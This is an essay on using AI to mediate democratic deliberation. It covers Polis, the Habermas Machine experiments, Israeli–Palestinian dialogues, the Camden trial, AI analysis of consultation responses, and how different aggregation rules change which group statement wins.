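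Landemore finds more promise in the French assemblies chosen by lot. A country could hold many of these, in person or online, and keep replacing their members. Each would be small enough for a real discussion, and over time the assemblies would hear the full range of views. Random selection also lets an assembly approximate what the whole public would think if it had the chance to deliberate. She points to Ireland, where about two-thirds of voters supported legal abortion in the 2018 referendum, close to the share in an earlier citizens' assembly. This is only one case, so it cannot show how often assemblies and voters disagree.

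AI could help with either design. In the published version of *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, Landemore answers her title's question with "a qualified yes". She rejects the shortcut of having an AI read everyone's written opinions and work out a consensus. She regards the result as a very good poll, and perhaps a good start to a deliberation, but the participants would not have exchanged any reasons.

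### Four principles for a mediator

Enríquez and colleagues turn the theory into four principles for AI in public deliberation. The first, preserving agency and autonomy, forbids a system to distort the information people need, hide options from them or press them towards a conclusion. The second is encouraging mutual respect. A system may flag an insult and suggest another wording, but it must leave the disagreement intact. The third, promoting equality and inclusiveness, covers translation, plain language and stopping any person, bot or organised group from taking over. The fourth is to augment active citizenship and never replace it, so people still have to form and defend their own views.

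Transparency is not on the list of goals because a manipulative system could disclose exactly how it works and still manipulate people. Speed is not on it either. AI should help people find information faster, but people change their minds while thinking about what somebody else has said, and that takes time. User satisfaction is left out because people may prefer flattery. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which participants saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although the two were equally slanted.

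They also cite evidence that AI can improve a discussion without deciding its outcome. In one experiment, a language model suggested more considerate wordings to people arguing with political opponents. Their conversations improved, but their opinions on the policy did not change. In another, a chatbot asked people to spell out their own arguments without giving them any new information, and their positions became less extreme. This second result is harder to reconcile with the principles. Moderate positions are not always better, since abolishing slavery was once an extreme position, and a mediator that reliably makes people more moderate affects the outcome even if it never states an opinion.

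A mediator that serves the participants' own judgement has a practical advantage over an expert guide, because participants can tell whether a summary matches what they think. To catch the mediator's mistakes, they need to see the draft and be able to respond to it. Polis and the Habermas Machine, the two best-known systems, let them do this in very different ways.

### How Polis maps opinion

On Polis, a participant sees one short statement at a time, usually written by another participant, and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Anyone can add a statement, but nobody can reply to one. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Many cells stay empty, because few people vote on everything.

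Polis then analyses the table using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. It uses the top two directions to place everyone on a map, where people who vote alike land close together. A second algorithm divides the map into opinion groups, and participants can see which statements set each group apart and which ones the groups agree on.

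Polis looks for common ground by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with a statement. Suppose 100 residents form two groups, 70 who favour closing the street and 30 who don't. All 70 agree with "Close it completely", as do 3 of the 30, which makes 73% overall. For "Whatever happens, keep morning deliveries", 49 of the 70 and 21 of the 30 agree, or 70% overall. The first statement is slightly more popular, but it scores 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1, while the second scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. (Polis also makes a small correction for groups with few votes.) A large group therefore cannot raise a statement to the top if the other group rejects it.

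Because this calculation uses only votes, Polis can find a consensus without interpreting or rewriting anyone's words, which Enríquez and colleagues see as an advantage. Taiwan's government has used Polis on questions such as how to regulate Uber, and Landemore reports that it produced reasonable agreements that the wider public could support. But in their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues point out that a system of separate statements and votes can miss the reasoning behind them. One resident may oppose the closure because her father cannot walk far, and another because he fears for his shop, but Polis treats them as the same if they vote the same way.

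### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine also works with the reasons. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They model it on the caucus mediator, who meets each side of a negotiation privately and then proposes something all sides might accept.

The participants, usually five, each spend five minutes writing an opinion and the reasons for it, in 65 words on average. A version of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind language model, reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements. The developers trained this version on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

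The preference model, a much smaller version of Chinchilla, then scores each draft for each participant, based on what that person wrote. The developers trained it on real participants' rankings, using the formula

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

where *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* are the model's scores for drafts A and B, and *P* is the chance that the participant prefers A. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.

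The system uses the scores to predict how each participant would rank the 16 drafts. It then runs a simulated election with these rankings, counting each participant's vote equally. Its voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, though other rules could pick different winners. The system repeats the procedure to get several winning drafts, which the participants then rank themselves.

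The top statement goes back to the group, and each member privately writes a critique. The machine then drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winning statement, and holds another simulated election. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The participants have the final say, but only on drafts that have already won an election in which the software voted on their behalf. They also never talk to one another. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler himself called the approach "minimally deliberative" at a 2025 event. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that Habermas never made consensus the aim of deliberation.

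### What the experiments found

The experiments took place in 2023 with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, most of them from an online research platform. The participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatise the National Health Service.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement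 summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

A 56% share against amateurs is a modest win, and a professional mediator might have beaten the machine. Neither the machine nor the human mediators had a round of critiques in this comparison, and critiques matter a good deal. In the other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. Some of that preference could have come from liking whatever they had worked on longest, so the researchers also had groups write critiques and then compare statements written with those critiques to statements written without them. The groups ranked the statements written with the critiques higher.

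Participants' views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement in a group as the gap between the percentage who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average after mediation. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change in groups that only read and rated their members' opinions, which is good evidence that mediation had an effect beyond exposure to other views. But views also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement had won, so a written compromise may have this effect whether a person or an AI drafts it.

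To measure how much weight minorities received, the researchers used software that turns text into numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they encoded a plain "yes" and a plain "no" and placed every opinion and group statement on the line between them. If the minority's opinions sit at 0 and the majority's at 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, its weight rose to 0.36, somewhat more than the minority's share of the group.

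But people's own views shifted more towards the majority, which grew in roughly 30% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The measure also tracks only which side a text leans towards, so a statement could lean towards the traders by the right amount and still leave out their best argument.

Finally, the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, sex, ethnicity, class and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed the same nine questions in small groups. Agreement rose here too. Support for making asylum easier to obtain went from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers looked for a slant in the machine's statements that could explain the shifts and found none, although this analysis was exploratory.

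### What researchers have tested since 2024

This is the founding result for AI mediation, and later systems still start from it. But the model is several generations old, the participants had nothing at stake, and no more than five people in any group responded to the machine.

A machine trained to win agreement may learn to be vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, using a measure based on concrete cases. For example, a varied set of readers might judge whether the statement "Deliveries may continue at reasonable times" permits a van at ten in the morning. If *x* is the average answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the ambiguity for that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). It is 1 when the readers split evenly and 0 when they all agree, as they probably would if the statement said "before nine" instead of "at reasonable times".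 A statement's score is its average ambiguity over many cases.

Language models playing different characters supplied the readers' answers. The researchers expected vaguer statements to have broader support, but found no such link when they applied the measure to a Polis discussion about Uber and to statements from the Habermas Machine experiments. Vagueness seemed to soften strong agreement without winning over opponents. This result is reassuring but preliminary, since they compared the simulated readers with real people on only one topic, speech at universities. A statement can also be bland without being vague. "The street should be safe for children" would face little opposition however precisely someone defined it.

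Bland statements may become a bigger problem as groups grow. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that a statement written to win the approval of a thousand people might be short and have little content. They suggest dividing the thousand into 100 tables of ten and finding common ground first at each table, then within each group of ten tables, and finally among the ten resulting statements. Participants could inspect the statement at every level. It is unclear whether the reasons people gave at their tables would survive all three rounds.

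People may also choose not to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, particularly if they already distrusted AI. Those who do join still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) treats this effort as the remaining obstacle and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but it abandons the fourth principle of Enríquez and colleagues. Flechtner's AI agents also did not change their views in discussion the way people do.

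### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the hardest real use so far, a set of dialogues held during a war. They ran from April to July 2024 with more than 100 people from Israeli and Palestinian peace organisations, in partnership with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of such organisations. Many of those involved doubted at the time that a constructive joint dialogue was possible.

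The organisers therefore began with separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and for Palestinian citizens of Israel. Each group named its values, hopes and "red lines", meaning what it would not accept from others and what it would not do itself. The top red lines that Israelis and Palestinians set for each other broadly matched limits the other side had set for itself. For example, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli participants had separately ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers shared such results to build trust before the joint dialogue, which had about 120 participants.

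In each dialogue, people wrote anonymous answers on the platform Remesh and voted on a sample of other people's. Software estimated how they would have voted on the rest. It then picked out the answers with support across the divides, partly by looking at the lowest level of agreement in any group, so a side with more participants had no advantage. A GPT-4 model, instructed to keep the participants' own wording, condensed these answers into clear statements. Native speakers corrected the drafts, and Israeli and Palestinian representatives jointly reviewed them.

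Everyone then voted on the final statements, and the count included no AI estimates. This is a stronger safeguard than a simulated election, because an earlier error by the model could not be mistaken for agreement unless people voted for it.

The joint dialogue produced five demands for world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group. Participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. Five messages to people in the region each received at least 84% agreement. The lowest figure was for a substantive political statement, a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements.

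The language model took hours to do drafting that can take months of negotiation, but people did some of the most important deliberating. When justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 was listed as a red line in the Israeli dialogue, some of the facilitators and others reviewing the result feared that this would forbid any discussion of why the attack happened. They talked it over and agreed that nobody should call the attack right but anyone could explain its causes, a distinction that shaped the rest of the process.

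Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were volunteers who already worked for peace, so the figures are weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general. They also acknowledge that they had no comparison group and published only some of the results. They suspect that searching for agreement favours harmless statements over ones specific enough for a peace deal.

### The Waves trial in Camden

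When the Camden trial began, Camden Council (2025) said it would "use the power of AI" to give thousands of residents a say in social care. The trial tested Waves, a design by Demos and its partners that alternates between a large online public and a small panel. Residents submitted 2,235 priorities in the first phase, and the panel of 41 then heard from experts, discussed the priorities and suggested actions. More than 550 residents commented on the emerging results, and 30 panel members returned for 12 hours of final sessions. They agreed on what they expected of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and the national government, and support for these five sets of expectations ranged from 83% to 97%.

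According to Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026), AI contributed very little to this. The first phase used Remesh, as the peacebuilders had, but the council discarded its predictions of how residents would vote because of unresolved technical questions. PSi, an audio platform meant to let small groups run their own discussions, still needed human help. Its ten-minute discussions were too short for members to rank 71 proposed actions, and nobody considered the whole list. Hardly anyone used KnowMore, a chatbot that answered questions from a fixed set of trusted documents. For the final sessions, the council went back to Zoom, with human facilitators and ordinary polls.

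The high levels of agreement therefore support patient human facilitation but provide almost no evidence about AI mediation. They may also make the process look slightly better than it was, because 11 of the 41 members had dropped out and some expectations, such as treating each other with kindness, are hard to oppose. Still, 93% of the members who answered a survey considered the outcome a fair reflection of the discussion.

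In the first phase of the trial, 59% of participants had never taken part in a council decision. Camden Council credits outreach through local organisations for this and says that technology alone does not guarantee scale. The £31,500 delivery budget excluded staff time, and staff did much of the work the software was supposed to save them.

Demos found that between 83% and 93% of panel members felt able to share their views in sessions without a facilitator, but there were also long silences, and one member noticed two people who barely spoke and seemed nervous. A mediator that prompted quiet members well would be useful, but the tools in Camden couldn't yet do this. The council still prefers to hold such discussions fully or partly in person.

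### When participants are mistaken or prejudiced

A mediator that serves the participants' judgement will also pass on their errors, and a round of critiques won't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed or harmful opinions can lead the Habermas Machine to produce an ill-informed or harmful statement. They screened out questions likely to provoke offensive remarks in their experiments, but a council deciding where to house asylum seekers cannot do that.

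The usual reply is that deliberation should include information. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly heard from a range of experts, and participants in deliberative polls receive balanced briefings. Experts explain what is likely to happen so that participants can decide what they want. The virtual assembly in the Habermas Machine experiments skipped this stage, so it is a weak test of how a well-informed group would behave. A chatbot could inform participants by drawing on vetted sources, as KnowMore was supposed to do.

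This is a good reply, but somebody has to choose the experts and vet the sources. In Camden, a "sounding board" reviewed the content to make sure residents had the evidence they needed. Anna Wright, the councillor responsible for adult social care, chaired it, and its members included senior council officials and national policy experts. Three of the six outside experts the council lists as speakers also sat on the board. They may well have been fair, and 97% of the panel said they had enough information, but residents wouldn't have known if an argument they had never heard was left out.

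The council also had a view about what residents should think, since its report to the Cabinet counts it as a success if more of them speak up for adult social care and for funding it properly. The panel did ask the national government for fair and sustainable funding. Perhaps any well-informed group would have done the same. But a resident who thinks the council should spend less on care might still ask whether the briefings led the panel to this conclusion, and it is impossible to tell from the published figures. The participatory model ruled out expert guidance from the mediator, but such guidance can still reach participants through the briefings.

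Information does less to correct prejudice. Suppose most of a group oppose a hostel for asylum seekers because they dislike foreigners. A mediator that reports this faithfully gives the prejudice the authority of a group statement, but it adds its own judgement if it leaves the prejudice out. Deliberative democrats reply that people find it harder to hold on to a bad reason when they have to defend it to those it would harm. That requires asylum seekers to be in the discussion and able to answer. Otherwise, only outside limits that don't depend on the participants' views, such as laws against discrimination, can protect them.

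The participatory model needs experts, then, but it can limit what they control. An expert who answers participants' questions has less influence than one who decides which questions come up. Camden partly did this by gathering further data for the panel's final sessions in response to themes residents had raised. It could have gone further by letting people who disagreed with the council choose some of the speakers.

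## The case for keeping AI away from formal decisions

The guidance and participatory models disagree about whose judgement an AI mediator should follow, but both place it between citizens and a decision. Some critics object to that position however faithfully the mediator works. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue against using language models in formal democratic decisions, those that bind people, such as an election or a council vote. They think the models can be useful in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold their leaders to account. But *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, a later paper that Lazar co-wrote, warns against trusting AI agents to advance democratic values by default.

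### What a vote does that a prediction cannot

Lazar and Manuali discuss six democratic values and hold that three of them, equality, authorisation and participation, matter for their own sake. If elections mattered only because they produce good laws and keep the peace, a machine that did both better could replace them. If the town with the shopping street held a referendum on closing the street to cars, each resident would have one vote, so an engineer would have no more power over the result than a bus passenger. A yes vote would give the council a permission it did not have before. The residents would also have made the decision themselves, rather than having someone else make the decision they wanted.

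Now suppose the council cancels the referendum and instead uses a language model to predict how each resident would have voted, based on everything residents have written about the street. Of 10,000 voters, 5,100 favour closure and 4,900 oppose it. The model wrongly predicts the votes of 10% of the supporters, perhaps because they write less, and 5% of the opponents. It predicts more than 92% of the votes correctly, but its totals are 4,835 for closure and 5,165 against, so it gets the result wrong.

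A better model would fix the count but not the larger problem. With perfect predictions the council would know what residents want, but no resident would have voted. Like the employer in Slater's furniture example, residents would get what they would have chosen without having authorised it. They would also lose their equal share of power, because whoever runs the model decides when to run it and what data it uses. Some people may not decide how to vote until they have to, so there would be no decision to predict before then. For example, a woman who has complained about traffic for years may look at the ballot paper, think of her neighbour's shop and vote no.

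Defenders of AI representatives reply that the usual alternative is having no say at all. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase that most tenants will hear about only afterwards. Nobody can attend every meeting that affects them, and a human delegate cannot attend them all or remember every tenant's view. The agents in *Habermolt* are meant to fill this gap by deliberating on their users' behalf.

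An agent that argued for an absent tenant might be better than silence. It would be better still if the agent told her about the meeting, explained the increase and asked how she wanted to vote, and the argument about authorisation does not count against that. If forty such committees needed her vote, she would probably stop answering. She could then appoint an agent to act for her, as she might appoint a neighbour, and if she did so knowingly, that would be a form of authorisation. The landlord could not appoint one for her. The argument is therefore strongest against a government that substitutes predictions for votes, and weaker against people who choose an AI delegate for small matters and can dismiss it.

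### Parties, unions and movements

Limiting AI to the informal sphere doesn't satisfy critics who think the available tools damage that sphere too, by treating the public as a collection of individuals. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, observes that the Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements from privately written opinions, has no place for parties, unions or associations. Its developers hope to scale it up to thousands of people. He replies that adding participants does not connect them to the millions who don't take part, which organisations have traditionally done.

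The complaint extends to citizens' assemblies. Their members are chosen by lot, take part as individuals and disband afterwards. No union sends a delegate, and no party has to defend the recommendations at the next election. Critics call this depoliticisation, because it turns a conflict between groups with opposing interests into a search for a better procedure. Technology can distract further from that conflict. In 2023 the European Commission gave goggles to members of a citizens' panel on virtual worlds so that they could meet in a simulated Commission building, but nearly all of the online session ran on ordinary video calls. The panel later recommended close cooperation with the private sector. Its members may have sincerely wanted that, but organised workers or consumers might have pressed for something tougher had they been represented.

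Palomo Hernández also argues that Google has a reason to build a machine for democratic agreement, because it makes AI look useful and safe and so weakens the demand for regulation. He regards the published research as partly marketing. He offers no direct evidence of the developers' motives, and a tool can be good even if its maker profits from the praise. But people can argue about facilitation and translation for years without asking who owns the model, and facilitators can't solve the problem of a council depending on one company's product.

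A related argument goes back to Dewey, who thought that a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and act on it together. On this view deliberation is useful, but democracy also needs organised publics that last. People who lose a vote are more willing to accept the result if they expect to win something later, and belonging to a lasting organisation gives them reason to expect that.

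ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota, brings together churches, Islamic centres, Black barbershops, rural white workers and about 500 childcare centres. Its organisers meet for four hours every other week. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the group were furious, while the Muslim coalition, the barbershops and some rural members supported the ruling. After difficult discussions they stayed together, and in 2023 they helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority. An AI summary of members' opinions in 2022 would have accurately shown the split, but it could not have replaced the years of meetings that made them willing to keep bargaining.

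The kidney reform was somewhat similar. Doctors, patients and donor families had to deal with one another repeatedly for about a decade, and most of them could accept a compromise that fully satisfied nobody. AI mediation is attractive because deliberation like this is slow, but the slowness may have helped the compromise hold.

However, organised politics leaves many people out. *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, published by DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, points out that the people now in power are very unrepresentative of everyone else. Tessler and colleagues add that groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate traditional consultations. Someone who looks after a sick parent at home has no union to speak for her. Strong associations do not always help democracy either, as civic groups in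 Weimar Germany contributed to the rise of the Nazis.

ISAIAH is also unusually successful, and most associations do not manage their quarrels so well. It offers something a panel cannot replace, but that is more a reason to connect panels with parties and movements than to abolish them. AI could even serve the organisations directly. A tenants' association might use an AI mediator to find out what its members agree on and then bargain with the council as an association. That use would belong to the informal sphere, and the members' relationships with each other would not depend on the software.

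### People who never meet

Palomo Hernández sees a theory of democracy built into the Habermas Machine. Participants write and rank alone, so nobody has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. The developers judge the system by its efficiency, fairness and scalability, and they designed it to produce agreement. A session would count as a failure if the parties ended it by discovering that they could not be reconciled. Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable". He thought people should enter a discussion open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way, but he did not think a discussion had failed if they still disagreed at the end.

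According to Palomo Hernández, the machine also fails to meet two of Habermas's requirements, reflexivity and fallibility. Reflexivity means that participants can challenge anything, including the procedure. In the experiments, a language model generated the questions from examples the developers had written, and the developers then screened the generated questions. One example asked whether horoscopes are good for people to read. Another asked about "further" increases in corporate taxes, which implies that these taxes have already gone up. Fallibility means that every outcome stays open to challenge, but the machine's procedure ends with a winning statement.

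Some of this criticism is unfair. Palomo Hernández concedes that generating questions is not strictly part of the machine and that participants could choose their own. He worked from published descriptions, since only the developers had used the system. The winning statement is also not binding. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a mediator could instead report that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would be a sensible way to end a deadlocked session.

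His objection to isolation is harder to answer. Participants' views moved closer together in the experiments, and he argues that persuasion among equals cannot explain this because they never argued with one another. The results partly support him, since reading one another's opinions without mediation had not brought people closer. But the researchers did not compare the machine with a live discussion, so the results don't show whether talking would have moved people further, or for better reasons.

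In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the philosophy and ethics of technology, argues that people making policy from separate pods, interacting only with a machine, would not be deliberating even if they all endorsed the result. In his view, disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value, and people have to show one another respect directly. The experiments measured agreement and endorsement but, as Sætra points out, not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. He also worries that people who see the machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

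These objections rest on the idea that citizens owe one another a human hearing. Residents who vote to close the street impose a burden on the trader, and they owe her, among other things, their attention while she explains it. With a mediator, they can outvote her without ever having listened to her, even if the group statement describes her objection accurately and gives it more weight than she could have won in a noisy meeting. They cannot pass that duty to a mediator, just as a person who has hurt a friend cannot send an assistant to apologise.

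Nobody could fulfil this duty towards everyone. If each of the town's 10,000 voters listened to every other voter for one minute, each would spend almost seven days and nights listening. Democracies have always relied on substitutes, such as representatives, petitions and newspapers. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who never meet largely miss out on trust, empathy and reciprocity, but they reply that a decision usually affects far more people than could fit in the room, and that including those people may be worth the loss. People may also be franker when their neighbours aren't watching. In surveys after the experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure. But a person can learn what the traders think without coming to respect any of them.

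AI doesn't have to keep people apart, though. Tang (2026), Taiwan's former digital minister, describes the country's response to fraudulent advertisements that faked the faces and voices of trusted public figures. Officials sent text messages to 200,000 randomly selected people and chose 447 by lot to mirror the population. These participants deliberated online in 44 rooms of about ten, while AI transcribed and sorted their arguments. They heard each other directly, and some had been victims of fraud. This seems a better model for a council than a machine that passes texts between strangers, at least where a few hundred people can spare the time.

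The Taiwanese case also makes it hard to separate informal help from formal decisions. DemocracyNext's *Democracy Needs AI That Listens* says the AI did not decide for the citizens, but their package was concrete enough to become law. If the AI had left out an argument while sorting, the omission could have affected the legislation.

### A council with 10,000 responses to read

Lazar and Manuali acknowledge in a footnote that there is no sharp line between formal and informal uses. Suppose 10,000 people respond to the council's advisory consultation on the shopping street. The councillors will still vote, but few of them will read every response, so most of what they know about the responses will come from a summary.

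LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* describes how, without AI, council officers read consultation responses one by one and assign them to topics by hand. Civic Tech Field Guide gives a UK government estimate that 30,000 responses take about 25 analysts three months. The government has built an AI tool, Consult, that suggests themes and sorts responses into them. According to Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days*, it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking its work, and the review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

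These savings are the strongest reason to use AI here, because a council that cannot afford to read responses may stop asking for them. But 22 hours is about 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000 responses. Unless several experts each spent that long, they had time to check the themes and look at some examples, but not to read most of the responses.

The government's evaluations suggest that the sorting is reasonably accurate. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of the tool's labels that are correct (*P*, for precision) with the share of the correct labels that it finds (*R*, for recall):

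$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If officers find 100 responses that mention disabled parking and the tool labels 90, including 72 of the officers' 100, its precision is 72/90, or 0.8, and its recall is 72/100, or 0.72. Its F1 score is about 0.76, the same as Consult's on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. For the water review, the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives scores of 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the team that built the tool, covers 87,738 answers to questions about disability benefits. It also found that Consult agreed with the 125 reviewers more closely than they agreed with one another.

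A reviewer who sees the tool's answer first may accept a label she would not have chosen herself, which would make the tool appear more accurate. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* describes tests of a similar tool with and without this influence. Highways Magazine reports that, without human oversight, that tool found about 75% of the themes people had identified. A summary that misses a quarter of the themes could still be useful to a councillor, but she would want to know which themes were missing.

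In the Scottish evaluation, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Correcting the others had a negligible effect on the overall ranking of themes, which the *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) calls "the key driver of policy recommendations". This is reassuring about accuracy, but if recommendations follow the ranking, Consult's sorting of responses is part of the formal decision, even if its role is described as informal help.

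A ranking by frequency also treats a consultation too much like a vote. If 4,000 people say closing the street will harm trade, and one bus driver points out that the diversion runs under a bridge too low for double-deckers, the driver's response may matter more than all the others, but it would come last in the ranking or might not appear at all.

English planning authorities have met some of these difficulties with PlanAI, a tool that summarises comments on local development plans. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), published by MHCLG, the local government ministry, reports that PlanAI cut analysis time in an initial trial from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. But in later trials, some authorities needed two to three weeks to redact responses, format data and repeat the analysis until they had usable results. Officers in Greenwich found comments filed under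 the wrong policies, and some early reports did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few. The ministry calls PlanAI's account impartial because the tool does not weight views, but giving three complaints the same prominence as 300 is a form of weighting.

In Greater Cambridge, respondents could refuse AI summarising. About 5% did, and officers analysed their responses in the traditional way. If the same share refused in the street consultation, 500 of the 10,000 respondents would be sure of a human reader. The choice respects people who distrust AI, but it means respondents have to ask for a human to read what they wrote.

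Tessler and colleagues' general answer to worries about AI power is that a mediator's outputs are proposals, which people can criticise, revise or reject. This works fairly well for the Habermas Machine, because participants can compare a statement with what they wrote. It works less well for the council, because residents may not see the summary before the vote and councillors have not read the responses behind it. Neither group can easily tell that the summary leaves out the low bridge.

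The UK government promises that officials will always review Consult's themes and how it sorts responses into them. The protection this gives depends on how much the officials read. From a random sample of 400 responses, they could estimate how common a theme is to within about five percentage points. But if ten people had mentioned the bridge, the sample would have about a two-in-three chance of missing them all. Human officers miss things too, and their summaries influenced councillors long before AI did. Still, a single model may make the same mistake thousands of times, which is less likely with 25 analysts because they tend to make different mistakes.

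English law already requires decision-makers to take consultation responses seriously. According to Local Government Lawyer, the High Court found that Lambeth, a London borough, had acted unlawfully in setting up a low-traffic neighbourhood because it had not conscientiously considered the responses. That case did not involve AI, but The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* warns that relying on AI could put councils in breach of the same duty, because AI's mistakes may be plausible enough that nobody checks them.

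The tool's help remains informal as long as the people responsible for the decision know the responses well enough to dispute the summary. OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes a government project in which AI helped with summaries but staff still read and checked every response. That saves less money, and a small council might not manage it. A cheaper safeguard would be to send each respondent the themes the tool had assigned to their comment, and to publish the summary for correction before the vote. The bus driver could then notice that the bridge was missing. If the council takes no such steps and its recommendations simply follow the ranking, the tool is taking part in a formal decision, and the objection to this applies even though the councillors still cast the votes.

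## Whether a mediator can be fair to everyone: combining and summarising views

A summary can mention every theme in a consultation and still be unfair in how much weight it gives each view. A group whose members disagree has no single view to report, so the mediator has to construct one, and several reasonable methods can give opposite results from the same opinions. This is a problem for supporters of AI mediation, who hope that a well-built system could read everyone's opinion and report what the group thinks without taking sides.

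### Five people and three statements

Suppose three residents and two traders rate three possible group statements about the shopping street out of 10.

| Statement | Each resident's rating | Each trader's rating | Total | Lowest rating | Total with traders counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close the street completely | 9 | 1 | 29 | 1 | 31 |
| B: close it at weekends | 6 | 5 | 28 | 5 | 38 |
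| C: keep it open but slow the traffic | 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 | 45 |

The five people's opinions stay the same, but the winning statement depends on how the mediator combines them. If it picks the statement with the highest total score, A wins, although the traders strongly dislike it. If it picks the statement with the best score from its least satisfied reader, B wins, although it is nobody's favourite. If it counts the traders' scores twice, perhaps because their livelihoods depend on the street, C wins.

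Economists call a formula that turns individual ratings into one score for the group a social welfare function. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a predecessor of the Habermas Machine around a family of such functions:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

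Here *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u<sub>n</sub>* are the ratings that the *n* people give, and α sets how strongly the rule penalises inequality. When α is 0, the formula gives the average rating, which ranks statements in the same order as the total. As α grows, low ratings count for more, until only the lowest one matters. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean.) In the street example, A scores higher when α is 0, but B scores higher once α passes about 0.12, so even a small penalty for inequality changes the result.

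No survey of the five people could show what α ought to be. Somebody has to decide how much total satisfaction to give up for the sake of the least satisfied, much like the choice in the kidney reform between total years of life and an equal chance for each patient. A requirement to treat everyone alike doesn't determine α either. Maximising total satisfaction and maximising the lowest score both meet that requirement, since neither result would change if two people swapped names.

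### Why the Habermas Machine uses rankings

Welfare functions work only if one person's rating of 9 means the same as another's. Bakker and colleagues assumed this for simplicity, but some people give high marks to everything, and others may exaggerate on purpose.

Suppose the traders learn that the highest total wins. They lower their ratings of A from 1 to 0 and raise their ratings of C from 9 to 10. A's total falls to 27, B's stays at 28 and C's rises to 29, so C wins although nobody has changed their mind. The rule that protects the least satisfied person is even easier to exploit. One trader acting alone could give A and B a 0, and C would win with a lowest rating of 3. The residents could likewise give C a 0, and every statement would then have a lowest rating of 0.

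Rankings remove this advantage. Majority comparison takes two statements at a time and counts how many people prefer each. A beats both B and C by three to two, so A wins. The traders' exaggerated ratings still put C first, B second and A last, so A wins again.

The Habermas Machine's designers dropped welfare functions because these weigh the strength of one person's preference against another's. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call this questionable and warn that it may reward people who overstate their feelings. The machine therefore converts its predicted ratings into rankings before running its simulated election.

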